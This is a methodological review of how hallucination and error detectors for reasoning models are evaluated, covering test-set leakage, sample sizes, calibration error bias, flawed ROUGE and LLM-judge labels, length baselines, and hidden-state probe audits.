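Splitting data into training and test sets by trace instead of by question can make a useless detector look perfect. Suppose a model attempts each of 1,000 questions ten times, and always answers the same 500 correctly and the other 500 incorrectly. If a random 80% of the 10,000 traces go into a probe's training set, nearly every test trace will belong to a question that also appears in training. A probe that only matches each trace to its question and looks up whether the answer was right would have an AUROC of 1 on the test traces, but 0.5 on new questions. Near-copies cause the same problem, so "What is 17 × 24?" and "What is 24 × 17?" belong in the same set.

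Khanmohammadi and colleagues used a stricter split, training their detectors on 10,000 questions from ten datasets and testing them on 51,951 questions from six others. This split estimates how well a detector transfers to new kinds of questions, while a random split of one dataset estimates how well it does on more questions of the same kind. A detector can do well on questions like those it was trained on and badly on new datasets, as Alves and Vermeersch's probe did.

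### How a test set leaks into the choice of method

A test set can influence a detector that never trains on it. Suppose a researcher invents 100 scores that are nothing but random numbers and tests each one on the same 100 right and 100 wrong answers. Every score has a true AUROC of 0.5, but the measured values vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

√[(100 + 100 + 1) / (12 · 100 · 100)] = 0.041.

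The best of the 100 scores will typically have a measured AUROC of about 0.60. If the researcher reverses every score whose AUROC was below 0.5 and averages all 100, the combined score reaches an AUROC of about 0.79 on the same answers, but it is still no better than chance on new ones.

Real research can follow the same pattern, though less crudely. A team tries another layer of activations or another prompt and keeps the change if the test score goes up. A whole field can do this unintentionally when each new paper starts from the methods that did best on a public benchmark. Once researchers have used a test set to make choices, it is effectively training data, and they need new questions to get an unbiased score. A larger test set reduces the problem. With 10,000 right and 10,000 wrong answers, the best of 100 random scores would have an AUROC of only about 0.51.

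Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried up to 100 configurations of each method and compared them on a fifth of the training questions instead of the test questions. Their best AUROC, 0.672, is still the highest of many test scores, but picking the highest should inflate it very little because there were so many test questions. Which method is best is less certain, because the best detector that reads activations scored 0.659 and both scores had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04 across the six reasoning models.

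### How many answers a test needs

If the true accuracy is p and the answers are independent, the measured accuracy of n answers falls within a margin w of it about 95% of the time when

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / w².

To measure an accuracy of 90% with a margin of three points, a test needs 385 answers; a margin of one point requires 3,458. If the claim is about accepted answers, only accepted answers count toward this total. If the detector accepts one answer in five, the test needs 1,925 questions to produce 385 accepted answers.

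Testing a claim that errors are rare takes the same calculation as learn-then-test. To support an error limit of 1% at 95% confidence, the test needs 299 accepted answers with no errors, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. If the plan allows one error, the test needs 473 accepted answers.

Good detectors often fail a test of this minimum length. A detector with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, completes 299 answers without an error only 22% of the time. At a true rate of 0.1%, it passes 74% of the time. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that a detector's error rate is above 1%.

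ECE has a further problem, which is that chance can only push it up. Suppose a perfectly calibrated detector gives 50 answers a confidence of 50%. The number of right answers will rarely be exactly 25, and ECE counts a surplus and a shortfall alike as error. For a bin of m answers with true accuracy p, the average gap is approximately

√[2p(1 − p) / (πm)].

With 50 answers at 50% accuracy, the detector appears to have an ECE of about 0.056. More bins of the same size would not lower this figure, because ECE averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, which cannot cancel out.

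| Answers per bin | Apparent ECE at 50% accuracy | Apparent ECE at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.028 | 0.017 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.008 |
| 5,000 | 0.006 | 0.003 |

A simulation shows how much of a measured ECE could be due to chance. The researcher replaces each correctness label with a random one that is "correct" with the probability the detector stated, then recomputes ECE. Repeating this many times gives the range of ECE values that a perfectly calibrated detector would produce on the same scores.

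The precision of an AUROC estimate depends on the number of wrong answers as well as the total. If a model gets 980 of 1,000 questions right, there are only 20 errors to rank. At an AUROC of 0.75, the standard error is then about 0.05, compared with less than 0.02 if 300 of the answers were wrong. As models get better at a benchmark, it becomes less useful for distinguishing good detectors from bad ones.

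All these figures assume independent answers, and repeated attempts at one question are not independent. With m attempts per question and a correlation of ρ between their labels, n answers carry about as much information on accuracy as

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. For 250 questions with ten attempts each and a correlation of 0.5, the 2,500 answers are worth about 455. If the attempts at each question always agree, they are worth 250.

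### Four large comparisons

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compares four detectors on 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions. The responses came from 12 models and only 2,000 questions, 250 from each of eight question sets. For multiple-choice questions, each model judged each of the four options ten times in separate prompts, so one question produced 40 responses per model. The study therefore provides a lot of evidence about how these models behave on those 2,000 questions, but much less about other questions than the number of responses suggests. However, all four detectors scored the same stored responses, so differences between them can't come from one detector receiving an easier set.

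The 347,496 traces of Khanmohammadi and colleagues cover far more questions, with one attempt by each model. They dropped about 6.5% of the outputs, most of which were empty or stuck in a loop. For the smallest model, Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning, 44,409 of the 51,951 test answers remained, compared with 50,792 for QwQ-32B, so the models' scores are based on somewhat different questions. The scores also leave out the failed outputs, which a user would have to deal with. The limit of 4,096 tokens per trace was tight for hard questions, since the reasoning models in Müller and colleagues' study averaged 4,194 tokens on GPQA.

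Two other studies focus on stated confidence. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary versions built on the same or a closely related base model. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University, tested commercial models and examined whether a second look at a trace improves its confidence score.

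| Study | Models | Test questions | Detectors | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues | Six open reasoning models, 4 to 33 billion parameters | 51,951 from six datasets | Stated confidence; detectors trained on activations, token probabilities or text | Best AUROC 0.672, best ECE 0.148 |
| Müller and colleagues | 12 open models, five of them reasoning models | 2,000 from eight question sets | Agreement, stated confidence and two methods based on token probabilities | Only agreement was well calibrated |
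| Yoon and colleagues | Six open reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters, and their ordinary counterparts | 6,000 from six question sets | Stated confidence | Reasoning models better in 33 of 36 settings |
| Mei and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Five datasets | Stated confidence, with and without a second look | Overconfident on hard questions |

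### Better calibrated than ordinary models, and still overconfident

Yoon and colleagues report that reasoning models are better calibrated than ordinary models. Mei and colleagues report that reasoning models are poorly calibrated, but they compared them with perfect calibration and tested no ordinary models, so the two results are compatible.

Yoon and colleagues count one reasoning model tested on one set of 1,000 questions as a setting, and the model wins if it beats its ordinary counterpart on every reported measure. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-32B had an accuracy of 71.8% and an ECE of 0.129. R1-Distill-Qwen, a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, had an accuracy of 72.7% and an ECE of 0.042. Because the accuracies are so close, the lower ECE is not simply due to more right answers. More than 80% of the ordinary model's answers fell in the two confidence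 bins around 85% and 95%, while the reasoning model's answers were spread over a wider range.

The figure of 33 out of 36 needs two corrections. For the four sets of harder questions, the main results include only the Brier score and AUROC. The appendix also gives ECE, and on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, R1-Distill-Qwen has an ECE of 0.105 against 0.094 for the ordinary model. The difference is well within chance, but it counts as a loss under a rule that requires strict wins on every measure, which leaves 32 out of 36.

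The second, more serious problem is that the published results for QwQ and for Qwen3 in its thinking mode are identical in all 24 values, including accuracy. Two different models are very unlikely to produce identical results, so one row is probably a copy of the other. If so, six settings have no data of their own, and the count becomes 26 out of 30. That is still a clear majority, but the 30 settings are not independent trials, because three of the six reasoning models were compared with the same ordinary model.

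The way the model states its confidence also matters. In the main experiment, models chose one of ten labelled ranges, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". Yoon and colleagues repeated the test with a plain number instead. The table gives ECE on NonambigQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Ordinary and reasoning model | Ranges: ordinary | Ranges: reasoning | Number: ordinary | Number: reasoning |
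|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 and R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.297 | 0.195 | 0.374 | 0.380 |
| GLM-4 and GLM-Z1 | 0.246 | 0.209 | 0.217 | 0.306 |
| EXAONE-3.5 and EXAONE-Deep | 0.302 | 0.288 | 0.357 | 0.330 |
| Qwen3 without and with thinking | 0.403 | 0.226 | 0.379 | 0.380 |

With plain numbers, three of the four reasoning models had a higher ECE than their counterparts, although two of those differences are negligible. On TriviaQA, all four still had a lower ECE. Their AUROC was higher in all eight comparisons. Their advantage in ranking therefore depends less on the format than their advantage in calibration does. Mei and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 100, so part of the overconfidence they found may come from the format.

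The models often stated confidence above 85% even when they were wrong. This did little harm to calibration on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, two older benchmarks on which every model scored above 90%. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen because GPT-4 had failed on them at least once, accuracy was below 40% and calibration was far worse. A model that always states 95% confidence would show the same pattern. Its ECE would be 0 if it got 95% of the questions right and 0.55 if it got 40% right. Low ECE on an easy benchmark is therefore no evidence that a model's confidence will fall when the questions get harder.

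Mei and colleagues measured this dependence as the correlation between accuracy and ECE. It was −1 for Gemini and −0.69 for Claude, which they take as a sign that Claude is better calibrated. Each correlation uses only five datasets, so the difference between them is uncertain. Mei and colleagues also compare their models with an early version of GPT-4, for which they give an ECE of 0.7. That figure must be a percentage, which is 0.007 on the usual scale. It comes from token probabilities, so the comparison can't show that training a model to reason made its stated confidence worse.

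Scores vary at least as much between tasks as between models. With the same prompt, R1-Distill-Qwen had an AUROC of 0.842 on MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions and 0.537 on the non-mathematical questions of SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. Khanmohammadi and colleagues' average of 0.603 for stated confidence lies between the two. Because scores vary this much within one study, differences between studies that used different questions are weak evidence of which models are better.

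### Longer reasoning and second looks

The two studies also seem to disagree about whether longer reasoning improves calibration. Yoon and colleagues used factual questions, where accuracy changes little along the trace. They cut each trace at every 10% of its tokens, from 0% to 100%, and had the model give an answer and a confidence at each cut. The reasoning models' calibration mostly improved as the trace went on. The ordinary models showed no consistent trend, and a few got worse.

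They then edited R1-Distill-Qwen's traces to find out which parts mattered. GPT-4.1 removed all the detours, such as alternatives that R1-Distill-Qwen had considered and rejected. On TriviaQA, ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.161, slightly worse than the 0.150 with no trace. Removing only phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" raised ECE to 0.109 but improved AUROC from 0.782 to 0.837. R1-Distill-Qwen then stated either 95% or 65% almost every time, and these two values separated right from wrong answers quite well. Whether this second edit appears harmful or helpful therefore depends on whether a study measures ECE or AUROC.

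Mei and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini between low, medium and high. The results are more mixed than their abstract's claim that models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning. Averaged over all datasets, higher effort improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8 points and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5. On SimpleQA, accuracy hardly improved and ECE rose.

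The evidence for overconfidence is strongest on questions that a model got wrong at every setting. Between low and high effort, ECE on these questions rose by about seven points for o3-mini and two for Claude. ECE is a strange measure for this group because, with no right answers, it equals the average stated confidence. Even a perfectly calibrated detector would have some confidence in answers that turn out wrong. The increase is more informative than the level, because it means that extra reasoning made the models more confident in answers it had failed to correct.

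These findings are reasonably consistent. Having a trace helps a model judge a factual answer, but forcing the model to continue past the trace's natural end may add nothing. When Yoon and colleagues added "Wait," to finished traces, calibration did not reliably improve. Whether more effort helps seems to depend on whether reasoning can solve the question. For example, a model that doesn't know when an artwork was made cannot work out the date by thinking longer.

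Mei and colleagues' remedy is a second session that reads the question, the first trace and the answer and, without changing the answer, estimates how likely it is to be right. In three different prompts, they asked simply for a judgement, asked for flaws, or asked for flaws with the original confidence hidden. In one example, a model gave 1961 as the year Jasper Johns commissioned Richard Serra, with 75% confidence. The second session flagged that the date came from guesses about the artists' lives and lowered the confidence to 20%. The correct year was 1969.

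On average over three hard datasets, the neutral prompt made ECE slightly worse and the two critical prompts improved it, but there was a large difference between models. Calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, most of all on SimpleQA. It got worse for Claude, whose share of answers with confidence between 90% and 95% nearly doubled. On one chemistry question that Claude had answered wrongly with 90% confidence, all three prompts raised its confidence to 95%.

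The improvement could arise simply because asking for flaws lowers a model's confidence in every answer, right or wrong. That alone reduces the ECE of an overconfident model. If a model gets 40% of its answers right and always states 95% confidence, lowering every statement to 75% cuts ECE from 0.55 to 0.35 without making wrong answers easier to identify. AUROC would show whether the second session lowers confidence more for wrong answers than for right ones, but Mei and colleagues report only calibration errors. Comparing the second session with simple rescaling on a calibration set would also show whether the session is worth running.

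### Agreement against the other signals

Müller and colleagues tested four detectors and found that only agreement among ten attempts was well calibrated. Models' stated confidence clustered at a few high values, though reasoning models did somewhat better, especially OpenAI's open gpt-oss models on hard questions. Another detector uses the probability a model gives the token for "true" when asked whether its own answer is true. This probability was often close to 100% whatever the answer. The last detector multiplies the confidence scores for individual tokens, so long responses got scores near zero.

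Müller and colleagues also studied the probabilities that models give to the labels A, B, C and D. After the training that turns a base model into an assistant, many models put almost all probability on one label. Among the reasoning models, gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral did the same, while Qwen3 and models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output kept more varied probabilities. Müller and colleagues observed that the models with more varied probabilities weigh several options in their traces. The difference is more closely associated with the company that made the model than with the model's size. This suggests that training methods are responsible, but the companies have not disclosed enough to test this.

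Müller and colleagues' finding that agreement is well calibrated deserves some caution, because Zollo and colleagues found that it was far from well calibrated on science and general-knowledge questions, with an average ECE of 0.144. The two results measure different things, which could explain the gap. On multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues measured the calibration of judgements about single options, three quarters of which are wrong, rather than of the final choice between them. They summarised calibration by the correlation between the confidence and accuracy of the bins, counting every non-empty bin equally. A correlation cannot reveal confidence that is too high throughout, but they also inspected the calibration curves, which would reveal it, so their finding doesn't depend on the correlation alone.

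Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not test agreement between traces because generating long traces repeatedly took too much compute. The ceiling they describe, an AUROC of about 0.67, therefore applies to detectors that use a single trace. Among those, more complex detectors scored little better. A network that links the stages of a trace according to their logical relations had an AUROC of 0.656, while a much simpler one that reads them in order had 0.653 and a better ECE. A detector that used only statistics of token probabilities reached 0.639. Nearly all methods were badly calibrated on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, which a hospital could not learn from an average over six datasets.

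### From these models to the frontier of 2026

None of the four studies includes a model released in 2026. The commercial models in Mei and colleagues' study were released between December 2024 and February 2025, and the open models in the other studies have at most 120 billion parameters. *Beyond Calibration* covers a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its figure is an AUROC, and the figure from *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* is a correlation. Neither figure measures how often answers with a stated confidence of 90% are right.

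Results on small open models can suggest what to expect from a frontier model, but the numbers may not carry over. Yoon and colleagues found that the calibration advantage of reasoning models grew with size, which is encouraging, but they measured it only up to 32 billion parameters. Differences between companies are another reason for doubt. If training methods determine whether token probabilities remain informative, a large model from one company may resemble a small model from the same company more than a large one from a competitor. The same may be true of stated confidence, since a second look had opposite effects on Claude and o3-mini.

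Commercial reasoning models generally don't reveal their activations or full token probabilities, so outside users cannot run most of the detectors that Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared. They can ask for a stated confidence, or pay for repeated attempts and check how often the answers agree. Based on the four studies, stated confidence will probably be too high on questions the model often gets wrong, and agreement will probably rank answers better but cost more. The studies don't give an error rate for either expectation that a user could rely on for a new model.

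The old benchmarks are also less useful for checking a frontier model's confidence, because it makes so few errors on them. A fair comparison with the smaller models would need questions that the frontier model gets wrong often enough to show whether its confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong.

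## Audits of labels, baselines and confounders

A detector can get a high held-out score without being good at finding errors. The grading rule may make mistakes that favour the detector, or the detector may mostly measure something trivial, such as the length of the answer. More test questions and a cleaner split solve neither problem. An audit checks the labels against human judgement to find the first problem, and compares the detector with much simpler ones to find the second.

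### A grading rule that fails long answers

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) is an audit of detectors for hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements by a language model. Many papers on such detectors had used ROUGE-L, a measure designed for summaries, to decide which answers were right. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in the answer and in a reference answer. If this sequence has m words, the answer a words and the reference r words, then

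ROUGE-L = 2m / (a + r).

An answer usually counts as right if it scores at least 0.3. One question in the audit asks when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference is "1813". A model answered in a twelve-word sentence that names the author and gives 1813 as the year of publication. It scores 2/13, or 0.15, and counts as wrong. When the reference is a single word, no answer longer than five words can reach 0.3. On a question about how many episodes a television season has, the wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and counts as right.

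The audit used two small non-reasoning models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The prompt told them to answer "as briefly as possible", but Mistral often wrote long answers. On NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, Mistral got 7.8% of the questions right when scored by ROUGE and 39.0% when GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference.

Three people labelled 200 of Mistral's answers to check which grader was more accurate. Precision is the share of the answers a grader marked as wrong that the people also marked as wrong, and recall is the share of the wrong answers that the grader caught. Both graders had a recall of 0.957, but precision was 0.736 for GPT-4o-mini and only 0.401 for ROUGE. The accompanying text contradicts the table by describing ROUGE as having high precision but missing many hallucinations. The table is almost certainly right, because all its figures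 fit a sample of 70 wrong answers and 130 right ones in which each grader caught 67 of the wrong answers, GPT-4o-mini marked 24 of the right ones as wrong, and ROUGE marked 100 of them as wrong.

These error rates do not apply to ordinary answers, because the sample favoured cases where the two graders disagreed. The graders must have agreed on at least 70 of the 200 answers, although an appendix suggests that they disagreed on all of them. When they disagree, exactly one of them matches the human label, so disagreement on all 200 answers would give 200 matches in total, but there were 270.

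The table gives the average AUROC of the same detectors under both sets of labels, over NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD (another set of factual questions). Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Eigenscore, eRank and LogDet measure how spread out the model's activations are. The detector in the last row uses only the length of the answer.

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, GPT-4o-mini labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, GPT-4o-mini labels |
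|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

The choice of labels changes which detector scores best. Under ROUGE, eRank narrowly beats the other published methods on Llama's answers, and Eigenscore does so on Mistral's. Under GPT-4o-mini's labels, semantic entropy is best for both models. Switching from ROUGE to GPT-4o-mini's labels steeply lowers every method's score on Mistral's answers, but it raises the scores of three of the six published methods on Llama's. The audit's conclusion that all methods drop steeply is therefore true only for Mistral.

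The abstract reports a drop of "up to 45.9%". This is the fall in perplexity's AUROC on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, from 0.852 to 0.584, divided by the lower value. Dividing by the starting value, as is normal for a drop, gives about 31%. Perplexity's margin over chance (0.5) is a more useful measure, and it fell from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three quarters.

None of the 108 separate AUROC values in the full version of this table is below 0.5, although 12 are between 0.50 and 0.52. This is suspicious because a score unrelated to the labels should land below 0.5 about half the time. One explanation is that the direction of each score, whether a high value meant a right or a wrong answer, was chosen after the labels were known. If so, the 0.852 for perplexity may mean that ROUGE tended to mark low-perplexity answers wrong, even though those should be the confident ones. This would fit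 the audit's finding that Mistral's perplexity tended to fall as its answers got longer, while Llama's tended to rise.

### Random label errors and errors that favour a detector

The effect of label errors on AUROC depends on whether they are related to the detector's score. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, derive the effect for random errors. Suppose half the answers are right and each label is flipped with probability p, whatever the answer. Let A be the AUROC with correct labels. Now draw one answer labelled right and one labelled wrong:

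- With probability (1 − p)², both labels are correct, and the answer labelled right scores higher with probability A.
- With probability p², both labels are flipped. The two answers have swapped roles, so the probability is 1 − A.
- With probability 2p(1 − p), one label is flipped. The answers are then both right or both wrong, and each is equally likely to score higher.

Adding these up gives

measured AUROC = (1 − p)²A + p²(1 − A) + p(1 − p) = A(1 − 2p) + p,

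which is the same as

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − 2p)(A − 0.5).

Random errors therefore multiply the AUROC's distance from 0.5 by 1 − 2p. If p is 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74, and one of 0.75 becomes 0.70. The better detector still scores higher, but the gap is smaller and takes more data to detect.

The loss is greater when most answers are right. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and the grader mislabels 10% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Then 180 answers are labeled wrong, but half of them are right, and a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 appears to score about 0.65. So a grader that seems accurate enough on a hard benchmark can make the evaluation unreliable on an easy one.

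Random errors cannot explain why most detectors scored higher under ROUGE, because they can only pull AUROC towards 0.5. Errors that depend on the answer can raise it. For example, suppose a test set has 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and half of each group is long. A detector that gives short answers high confidence and long ones low confidence has an AUROC of 0.5. If the grader marks every long answer wrong, it mislabels 50 right answers, a quarter of the total. Only the 50 short right answers are still labelled right. Of the 150 answers labelled wrong, the 100 long ones have lower confidence than these, and the 50 short ones tie with them. Ties count as half, so the measured AUROC is (100 + 25) / 150, or 0.83.

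ROUGE makes errors of this kind. In *The Illusion of Progress*, answers of more than 100 tokens consistently failed the 0.3 threshold, whether or not they were right. Under ROUGE labels, answer length had the highest AUROC in the table for both models. Repeating sentences in Mistral's answers adds no information, but it raised AUROC on NQ-Open under ROUGE labels from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four. Eigenscore and eRank, the detectors that lost most on Llama's answers, had correlations of 0.76 to 0.89 with answer length.

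A language model used as a grader avoids this fault but may make the same mistakes as the detector. Suppose a detector gives the same high confidence to 100 right answers and to 30 wrong ones that rest on a common misconception, and low confidence to 70 other wrong answers. Its true AUROC is 0.85. If the grader makes the same mistake and labels those 30 answers right, all 130 answers labelled right have high confidence and all 70 labelled wrong have low confidence, so the measured AUROC is 1. The risk seems greatest when the detector and the grader are both language models trained on similar data. Including a reference answer in the grader's prompt should reduce this risk, because the grader then only has to compare meanings.

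Measuring the size of this effect in practice requires labels from another source, such as people. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a benchmark with human labels, each based on up to six annotations. The paper reports that a plain language model prompted as a judge did about as well on this benchmark as more elaborate detectors. Because people made the test labels, this result can't be due to a model grader that makes the same mistakes as the judge.

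TRIVIA+ also gives some independent evidence that very low ROUGE overlap with the reference is a poor sign of a hallucination. To collect more hallucinations, Chen and colleagues kept only questions on which a large commercial model's answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1, and then added the answers of two other models. Annotators found hallucinations in only 35% of the resulting samples. They judged whether the source text supported the answer, which is not quite the same as whether the answer was right.

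Label errors in the training data can also make the detector itself worse, whereas errors in the test labels only distort its measured performance. Chen and colleagues found that training label errors which depend on the sample, like those of a real grader, hurt detection considerably more than random ones.

### Choosing a grader with the results in view

When graders disagree, a researcher can make a method look better by choosing among them. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much room this leaves. They compared 14 detectors on several combinations of model and question set, and counted how often each was among the best three. Their reference was the average result over many language-model judges. They then picked the grader that suited each detector best:

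| Detector | In the best three, average over judges | In the best three, most favourable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Answer length | 31.2% | 56.2% |

This can happen without anyone intending it. A team has more reason to look for faults in a grader after a disappointing result than after a good one. Some common graders have faults that are easy to miss. In a widely used implementation, ROUGE-2, which compares pairs of words, returns zero whenever the answer or the reference has only one word. Many references in these question sets are that short.

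A single language-model judge also adds noise, because its verdict can change with the prompt, the model and the random choice of tokens. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that this variation alone could give a measured AUROC a standard deviation of up to 0.04, as large as many of the differences between published detectors. They recommend computing AUROC separately under each of several judges and averaging the results. Four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and more than about ten brought little further benefit.

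Averaging across judges removes only the errors on which they differ. It doesn't help when the reference answer is wrong, since every judge sees the same one. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most and found obvious faults in most of them. One question asks what kodkods, margays, oncillas and caracals are, and its reference answer is "(Wild) at", presumably a garbled "wild cat". Another asks who became Prime Minister of Canada in November "last year" without giving the year. Checking where judges disagree is an easy way to find such questions, but it would miss a faulty reference that all judges accept.

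Some tasks avoid the problem because a program can check the answer, for example by running code against tests or verifying that a text meets exact requirements such as a word count. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the ranking of detectors changed again on these tasks and that simple methods often did well. A detector's rank on factual questions is therefore weak evidence of its rank on programming tasks.

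### Length as a baseline

Length is still a fairly good detector when the labels are better, though it no longer looks excellent. *The Illusion of Progress* repeated its comparison of detectors after adding five example questions and answers to the prompt, which made the models' answers shorter and more uniform. With GPT-4o-mini's labels, the average length of ten attempts had an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral. Only semantic entropy did better, at 0.732, while Eigenscore had 0.694 and perplexity 0.635. For Llama, average length had 0.721 and the best detector, perplexity, had 0.784.

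Length and error may correlate for two reasons. If a grader fails answers because they are long, the correlation is an artefact. If models tend to ramble when they don't know the answer, length is real information, and a detector may legitimately use it. But a detector that needs ten attempts or access to activations should then predict errors better than a word count does, or the extra computation or access isn't justified. The link between length and error could also disappear when someone changes the prompt or trains the model to be brief, and a detector that depends on it would then get worse for no visible reason.

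Test sets can contain other shortcuts. The hallucinations in HaluEval came from a language model that was asked to write them. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier that reached an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, of 99.6% on this set. The same kind of classifier reached only 66% to 69% on two sets of hallucinations that models had produced without being asked to. Hallucinations were rarer in those two sets, which tends to lower F1 scores, but this cannot account for a gap of 30 points. The classifier had probably learned to recognise the style of invented errors. When a simple text classifier scores near 100%, the test set may be flawed, and any elaborate detector would score well on it too.

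### A probe against eleven features of the text

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for reasoning models in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and 35,854 difficult mathematics problems. Each model wrote 144,000 traces, about four per problem. The smaller model got 80% of them right and the larger one 83%.

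The main probe is a small neural network with more than 15 million parameters. It takes the activations from two layers at each step of the trace and predicts whether the final answer will be right. The text baseline is a set of decision trees that use eleven features of the text and no activations. These features include how often the model checks its work or backtracks, where the final answer appears, and the number and average length of sentences.

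| Measure | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the probe | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| AUROC of the text baseline | 0.778 | 0.773 |
| Difference, with 95% interval | 0.035 (0.032 to 0.039) | 0.036 (0.032 to 0.040) |
| AUROC of the probe after controls | 0.729 | 0.722 |
| ECE of the probe | 0.014 | 0.024 |

Counting sentences and backtracks predicts errors almost as well as the probe, whose AUROC of 0.81 would on its own suggest that the activations contain a lot of information about errors. Before evaluating the probes, Subhnil and colleagues decided to count a probe as using information in the activations only if it beat the best baseline by at least 0.05. (A later section covers how to choose such a margin.) The probe failed this test at both sizes, although the difference was clearly above zero. With so many traces, even a tiny difference would be statistically significant, so significance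 alone would have been a very weak test.

When Subhnil and colleagues gave the decision trees the probe's score as a twelfth feature, AUROC rose by about 0.04. The activations therefore add a little to the other eleven features, but most of the probe's AUROC does not require them.

The choice of baseline decided the outcome. Logistic regression, a simpler model, reached only 0.755 and 0.738 with the same eleven features. The probe would have beaten that baseline by 0.059 and 0.071 and passed. A required margin is easier to meet when the baseline is weak, and researchers who hope their probe will win have little incentive to strengthen the baseline.

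The "after controls" row reports a separate check for confounders, which removes the part of the probe's score that a regression can predict from five variables: the length of the trace, the difficulty and source of the problem, the length of the answer, and whether the answer is a number. AUROC fell from about 0.81 to between 0.72 and 0.73, so these variables account for a little over a quarter of the probe's lead over chance, and the adjusted AUROC is still well above 0.5. It is not comparable with the text baseline's 0.77 to 0.78, because the baseline was not adjusted in the same way. The adjustment may also remove real information, since the score of a probe that detects when the model is struggling will be related to difficulty.

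A mistake in locating tokens makes the comparison less certain. The stored activations come from positions up to 512 tokens earlier than intended, and for about half the traces, the activations for the final step belong to an earlier step. Subhnil and colleagues disclose the mistake but did not repeat the experiments. A corrected probe might do better and could conceivably pass the margin.

### Three ways for a trace to fail

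The label "wrong" covers failures that call for different responses. Sometimes another attempt would succeed, and sometimes no number of attempts would help. Subhnil and colleagues separated these cases by cutting each wrong trace at many points and letting the model continue from each cut 8 or 16 times. The share of continuations that reach the right answer estimates the chance of success from that point. They then assigned one of three types:

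- In a capability gap, the chance of success is at most 10% from the start and never rises above that.
- In a near miss, the model could still have succeeded from the last cut, but this attempt ended in a wrong answer.
- In a derailed trace, which the paper calls a PIT, success is possible at first and then becomes unlikely for good.

The words "for good" matter because a low share can be due to chance. Suppose the share of successful continuations is 0.625 at the start and 0, 0.375, 0 and 0 after each of the next four steps. The trace derailed at the third step, the first point from which every share is at most 0.1. The zero after the first step doesn't count because the trace was still recoverable after the second, when the share was 0.375.

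Subhnil and colleagues counted a wrong trace as missed if the probe gave it a confidence of at least 50% at the final step:

| Type of failure | Share of wrong traces, 4B | Missed, 4B | Share of wrong traces, 8B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 56% | 71.7% | 53% | 79.7% |
| Derailed trace | 39% | 71.4% | 38% | 81.5% |
| Near miss | 5% | 49.0% | 9% | 46.6% |

At 8B, the probe was worst at catching derailed traces, in which a particular step had spoiled an attempt at a solvable problem. It missed about 81% of these and 47% of the near misses.

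These miss rates are compatible with the low ECE. Suppose the probe assigns 90% confidence to 100 traces, and 90 of them are right. The group is perfectly calibrated, whichever types of failure the other ten belong to. All ten could be derailed traces, while the near misses are in groups with lower confidence. This is possible because less than 20% of these traces have wrong answers. We also can't check calibration separately for each type of failure, since no type contains any right answers.

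The high miss rates are partly due to the cutoff. A constant detector that gives every trace of the 8B model a confidence of 83% would have an ECE of zero and miss every failure. When a model is usually right, a calibrated probe will rarely report less than 50%, so a user who wants to catch more errors has to set a higher cutoff. The difference between derailed traces and near misses is more informative because it doesn't depend on the cutoff. In a random pair with one of each, the probe gave the derailed trace the higher confidence 76% of the time at 8B and 67% at 4B.

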